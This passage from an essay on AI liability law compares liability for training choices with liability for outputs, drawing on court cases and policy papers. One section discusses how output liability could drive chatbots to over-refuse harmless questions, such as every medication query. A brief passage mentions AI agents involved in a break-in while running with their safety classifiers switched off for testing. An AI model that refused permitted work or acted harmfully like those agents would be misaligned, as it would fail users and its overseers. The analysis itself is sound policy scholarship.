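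Competition discouraged delay, which lets rivals catch up, and Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But competition also encouraged safety, since a reputation for it can attract staff and customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls such effects "market-like forces".

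Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, although one morning's trading is too little to show why. Regulation and reputation probably explain the pause better than liability does. If so, the pause is poor evidence that current liability law makes developers hold back dangerous models, and a company with less to gain from looking careful might have released them.

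### Fewer records, foreign training and too many refusals

Liability for training choices can discourage developers from recording them. Suppose good records of the training data would raise the share of harm the developer pays for from 40% to 60%. The developer's lowest cost would rise from 30 to 40, so it would prefer not to keep records even if doing so were free. Without records, engineers would find it harder to trace faults, which would make the product less safe.

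Rules of evidence can reduce a developer's incentive to keep poor records. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, for example, failing to produce evidence counts against the developer in court.

A duty that depends on where training happens gives developers a reason to train abroad. In the two-filter example, a developer under a training duty alone saves 20 by moving its training abroad. If it also pays for 60% of the harm its outputs cause, moving saves only 2, because it would still pay for harm in the countries where it sells, and training on unfiltered data would increase those payments. The AI Act avoids much of this problem by applying to models offered in the EU wherever developers trained them.

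Liability for outputs can also make a chatbot refuse too much. Suppose a stricter output filter would prevent another 5 units of harm but block harmless answers worth 10 units to users. If the developer pays for all the harm and loses only 1 unit in subscriptions, it will install the filter, although society loses more than it gains. A deployer might block every question about medication after one lawsuit over a dose. Uncertain law makes this worse because, as Shavell notes, companies may take excessive care if they fear a court will wrongly find them negligent. Users can switch to a less cautious competitor, which limits the problem unless every company faces the same risk.

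Training duties tend to favour large companies. A developer with a tenth of a large rival's users might cause only 10 in harm with the same model, but filtering its training data would still cost about 20, because the cost depends on the amount of data. The duty would make it spend 20 to prevent at most 6 in harm, while the rival could spread the same cost over ten times as many customers. Exempting small developers would help them compete but would also exempt any dangerous model they released with open weights.

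Liability for outputs can instead favor smaller companies, because a small company with few assets has less to lose from a disaster than a large one. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage, though the premiums might drive some small companies out of the market.

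## Where the cases agree and differ, and the arguments for each rule

A chatbot can copy a novel, defame a stranger, injure its user or help a thief. A different body of law governs each of these harms, and each gives training choices and outputs a different role:

| | What triggers liability | Role of training choices | Role of outputs | Who is liable | What puts it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
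| Copyright | Copying protected expression without permission or a legal exception | Copying for training can infringe by itself | An output can also infringe, and can weaken a fair use defence of the training | The developer for training; usually the company running the chatbot for outputs | Damages, a licence or an order to stop copying |
| Defamation | A false, damaging statement that reaches someone else | Evidence of whether the developer took care | The output is the wrong itself | The company whose system made the statement, though American courts have not settled this | Damages or an order not to repeat the statement |
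| Product liability | A defect that injures someone | A bad choice may be the defect | Evidence of the defect, and often the way it causes injury | The developer, the deployer or both | Compensation |
| Dual-use tools | A user's wrongdoing that the maker intended to assist | Evidence that the developer tailored the model to misuse | The means by which the user does harm | The user, and the maker if it had that intention | Damages afterwards, or limits on release beforehand |

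The last row gives the rule from *Cox*, which covers only copyright. Negligence law can also cover misuse that the maker never intended.

### Why the stage depends on the harm

These differences mostly follow from what each body of law protects. Copyright protects an author's control over copying, so someone who photocopies a whole novel may infringe it even if nobody else ever sees the copy. Defamation law protects reputations, so writing down a false accusation defames nobody if no one else reads it. Product liability protects people and their property, so a badly designed product that harms neither gives nobody a claim. With dual-use tools, courts also have to consider the many people who use them lawfully, which is one reason they ask what the maker intended.

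Evidence about a model's outputs still affects claims about its training, and vice versa. The absence of infringing outputs helped Anthropic defend its training in *Bartz*, while close copies in Suno's outputs helped defeat its defence in Munich. In *Walters*, OpenAI defended an output with evidence of its efforts to reduce invented answers.

The cases differ most over fault. The record labels in *Cox* had to prove intent, and Walters, as a public figure, had to prove actual malice. Garcia's negligence claims required only carelessness. The Munich publishers did not need to prove fault to get an order against Google. A developer who takes the same care can therefore be liable under one body of law but not another.

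Courts have agreed more about users. Judges in Munich and London refused to let a company blame a user who had made an ordinary request. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) connects the Munich ruling against Google to an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A phone company is not liable for what its customers say, whereas a newspaper is liable for the words it chooses to print. Cox resembled the phone company, but a chatbot's deployer is closer to the newspaper because its own system composes the answer. Copyhype (2026) quotes lawyers who expect copyright owners to rely more after *Cox* on the argument that the AI company made the infringing copy itself.

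### The case for outputs alone

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that rules for everyday AI address "outputs, not inputs". It argues that an illegal act stays illegal when somebody uses AI to commit it, so the government can mostly rely on existing laws. In copyright, Google would ask whether a particular text or image copies an existing work, regardless of how the system produced it. The paper compares training on public web pages to an art student finding inspiration in a gallery.

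In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the investment firm a16z, which funds AI start-ups, calls regulating development a "bank shot", an indirect shot off the side of a billiards table. To prevent fraud, the firm would prosecute fraudsters rather than make everyone who builds a useful tool assess whether somebody might commit fraud with it. Perault (2025), writing for the same firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that people sometimes hit each other with hammers, but legislators don't create a separate legal regime for making them. Both papers also argue that start-ups can afford paperwork and lawyers less easily than their large competitors.

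Supporters of this approach disagree about who should be liable. a16z wants courts to presume that users are liable for the outputs they prompt, unless the developer is clearly at fault. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, would hold the company liable for any advice that would make a human adviser liable. a16z's presumption works well when a fraudster asks for a fake invoice, but it works poorly in *Walters* because the user never asked for an accusation. a16z accepts that developers and deployers can make a system safer more easily than users can, but fears that they would block too many harmless requests if held liable.

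The US government leans the same way. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to protect creators from infringing outputs and to leave the legality of training to the courts, although the administration believes training is lawful. It would also bar states from punishing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the government has urged the courts to separate internal training from public outputs. Colorado has moved in this direction too. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* reports that the state revised its AI law in May 2026 to focus on outcomes, so a business must notify a consumer when AI materially influenced an important decision against them.

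Google exempts the most advanced models from its principle. For dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, it wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight to set standards for building, testing and deploying models. Developers would have to confirm before release that they had followed their published safety rules. Google also supports mandatory safeguards for children who use chatbots. Google, a leading advocate of judging outputs, therefore accepts rules that apply before any harm occurs when the potential harm is gravest or the users are most vulnerable.

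### The case for liability at training

In comments to the White House science office, the Authors Guild (2025), an association of more than 17,000 American writers, argued that unlicensed training takes away authors' right to decide who uses their work and how. The Guild sees no reason why AI companies should get books for free when they pay for electricity, data centres and programmers. It says that full-time professional writers earn a median of $20,000 a year from all their writing-related work.

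The Guild does not ask developers to license every web page. People don't usually write social media posts or comments for sale, so training on them generally doesn't affect their value. For books and journalism, the Guild points to dozens of licensing deals, including some by HarperCollins, Wiley and the *Financial Times*. These deals make its demand more practical than opponents sometimes suggest, though large publishers can negotiate them more easily than individual authors.

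In a motion of 4 September 2026, the Authors Guild (2026) and other claimants asked Judge Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, to rule without a trial that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed copyright. The claimants object to the companies pirating books, copying them for training and trading them with each other. None of these acts depends on what ChatGPT outputs. The litigation was still pending in November.

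A rule about training can also be justified by danger rather than ownership. On this view, developers should leave some capabilities out of their models instead of relying on safeguards that users might remove. Singhal comes close to this view by proposing that governments decide what data developers may collect and use for training, and for what purposes. Singhal argues that limits on large models are not enough, because even a fairly small model can become dangerous if someone trains it on sufficiently specific data.

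Singhal also suggests ways to enforce such limits without relying on the developer's word. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that regulators can detect it, though this does not show what data the developer used. Statistical tests can indicate whether a model learned from a particular dataset, and publishers can plant marked passages in their texts to expose unauthorised use. These methods would be much less reliable for catching a small model trained on a few dangerous papers, since such training needs little computing power.

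Limits on what a model may learn make the most sense for knowledge that has few legitimate uses and comes from a small number of documents, as some virology does. They make less sense for a dual-use capability such as finding software flaws.

### Grading responsibility by stage

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026), a professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that existing law can assign responsibility at every stage of building and using an AI system. Hilbert divides the process into five layers: someone chooses what the system should optimise, the developer trains it, a deployer puts it into a product, a user writes a prompt, and those who operate and use the system watch for harm and correct it.

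Hilbert explains the grading with dice. The maker of a die that can land only one way knows the result of every roll, while the maker of an ordinary die does not know the next number but has chosen the odds. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developer shaped the odds through training. The developer is therefore less responsible for a particular sentence than someone who wrote it deliberately, but cannot escape responsibility by saying it was unpredictable.

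For each layer, a court would ask whether the party made the choice, whether that choice caused a foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility the party should bear. Suppose a pharmacy puts a developer's model into a chatbot and turns off the safeguard that stops it from giving advice on doses. A customer follows a dangerous answer despite a clear warning and loses $100,000 in medical costs and wages. A jury might assign 60% of the fault to the pharmacy, 30% to the developer and 10% to the customer. The pharmacy would then owe $60,000 and the developer $30,000, and the customer would bear the remaining $10,000.

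Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark as evidence that companies can control such risks. On its test for emotional grooming and manipulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8%, the later GPT-5.2 scored 90%, and GPT-5.4 fell to 77%. Hilbert concludes that such results reflect commercial choices rather than unavoidable limits of the technology. The rise to 90% shows that a much safer model was possible. The later fall is weaker evidence of a choice, because a developer can accidentally make one behaviour worse while improving another.

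The framework does not explain why the pharmacy's share should be 60% and not 40%. Juries make similar judgments after car crashes, but most jurors know how to drive and few know how to fine-tune a model. Hilbert also suggests that, with adequate warnings, responsibility for an open-weight model could move from its developer to deployers and users. This may be fair to the developer, but it could leave an injured person with a claim against a user who has no money. (Hilbert has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.)

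### When compensation comes too late

Liability for outputs usually begins with an injured person. Damages can replace a lost licence fee, but they cannot reverse a child's death or a pandemic. Hilbert calculates from OpenAI's figures that about 630,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and lawsuits over such harm take years.

Defenders of the approach reply that liability also works before harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay damages will take precautions. a16z adds that most American law punishes conduct only after it happens, and compares some proposals to the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Lawsuits over past harm can also lead to future rules. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026), hopes that cases like *Garcia* will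 lead to requirements to test models for specific harms before release.

The reply works for harms a company can afford to pay for, but not for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports holding AI companies liable but objects to treating liability as an argument against regulation. He is right that a country can have both, as it does with aircraft and medicines.

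Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects instead that most existing laws depend on identifying a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution. Such laws can miss more diffuse harm. For example, a local newspaper may lose readers and advertising because chatbots summarise its reporting, even if no summary clearly copies an article.

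Google could answer that a rival newspaper may also repeat facts and win readers, so the same loss would be lawful without AI. This is consistent, but it assumes the old rule still works when one company can summarise every newspaper at once. Liability for training would not reliably help the newspaper either, because many chatbots retrieve articles when they answer.

### Learning that hurts nobody

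Microsoft (2026) argues in its own motion in the OpenAI litigation that the authors "struggle in discovery to substantiate their feared harms". The law professor Matthew Sag also argues that training should not be restricted because of market dilution, the harm from many competing works that copy nothing. Liability for training seems to punish a company for learning if no reader receives a copy and no author loses a sale.

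The authors answer that they have lost both control of their work and the fee they could have charged for it. Someone who sneaks into a half-empty cinema takes no one's seat but still owes the price of a ticket. But this comparison assumes that the authors had a right to charge, which the two sides dispute. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* sided with the developers on this point, though the authors have a stronger case over pirated books.

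Google's compromise is to let website owners opt out of training through robots.txt. Digital Content Next, which represents publishers, replied in a letter quoted by PYMNTS that copyright law "is not an opt-out regime". Gondwe adds that a freelance journalist or a small African publisher may never discover that a developer used their work, whereas a large media company has engineers and lawyers. An opt-out also does nothing about copying that has already happened.

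Supporters of a training rule that concerns safety can compare it to the ban on drunk driving, which applies even to drivers who get home without hitting anyone, because waiting for a crash would be worse. The comparison is persuasive only if the training choice really increases the danger. The filtering experiments support this much better for virology papers than for toxic conversations. A duty to filter toxic conversations would deserve a16z's description as a "bank shot", meaning an indirect way to prevent harm.

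### Paying twice for one harm

A developer that can be liable at both stages might pay twice for the same harm. Dividing the damages by fault prevents this in the pharmacy example, because the shares never add up to more than the customer's $100,000 loss.

The division matters more if one company cannot pay, for example because the pharmacy goes bankrupt. a16z wants each defendant to pay only its own share, so the customer would receive only the developer's $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the customer could collect the whole $90,000 from the developer, which could then try to recover $60,000 from the pharmacy. Hilbert would keep this rule for harm that nobody can divide cleanly. Joint and several liability is hard on a start-up that caused a small part of a large loss, but a16z's alternative leaves the unpaid share with the customer, who was the least at fault.

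Copyright claims can overlap in another way. If training and answering are separate acts, as Guadamuz argues, a novelist could seek one payment for the training copy and another for an output that reproduces a chapter. Both payments are reasonable if they cover different losses. But if the training payment already covers the risk that the model will reproduce the book, a court should subtract that part from the damages for the output.

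Fines are harder to account for because they go to the government, not the victim. A developer could pay a fine for poor training data and then compensate a patient the resulting model injured. The patient would not be paid twice, but the developer would pay more than the harm it caused. As in the two-filter example, the extra cost is worthwhile only if developers would otherwise escape paying for much of the harm.

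### When everyone contributed

Singhal's *The Conscience Fallacy* describes how blame can shift from people to the model. A model's judgment comes from the people who wrote its data, ranked its answers, drafted its principles and set the limits for its tests. Training combines their contributions in one set of weights. When the model does something terrible, observers say that it "went rogue" and overlook the people who shaped it.

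Singhal calls this the reverse of a "moral crumple zone", the scholar Madeleine Elish's term for a human operator who takes the blame for a machine they could hardly control. Here, people blame the machine for what other people did. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Hilbert says the agents were running with their safety classifiers deliberately switched off so that the test would measure their full abilities. A report that mentioned only rogue agents would leave out that decision.

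Contributing to a model is not enough reason to hold someone liable for it. Someone who posted a recipe online ten years ago may have influenced a chatbot's answer but could not have predicted or prevented it. Singhal would hold people and institutions accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. That test excludes most contributors and usually leaves the developer, the deployer and sometimes the user. The Munich court reasoned similarly in *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

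Control still cannot settle every case. The developer controls pretraining and the deployer controls the output filter, so both may have been able to prevent the same injury. A court would then have to divide the damages. A developer can also give up control by publishing the weights, so courts should consider who had control at release as well as at the time of the harm.

Proving who had control requires records that the injured person rarely has. Under Singhal's proposal, a developer that keeps its training practices secret would have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registered those practices with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognised standard. This would give developers a reason to keep good records, although a small company might struggle to disprove a weak claim. Hilbert suggests another approach, based on the American law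 on polluted land, in which each contributor is liable for its share and has to produce the evidence if it disagrees.

Some victims would still be unable to identify a responsible company. Hilbert suggests compensating them from a common fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which gets its money from a tax on every dose. About 60% of that fund's awards come through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could pay victims without years of argument over training data, but if every developer contributed at the same rate, a careless one would pay no more than a careful one. Hilbert would therefore keep liability for fault alongside such funds.
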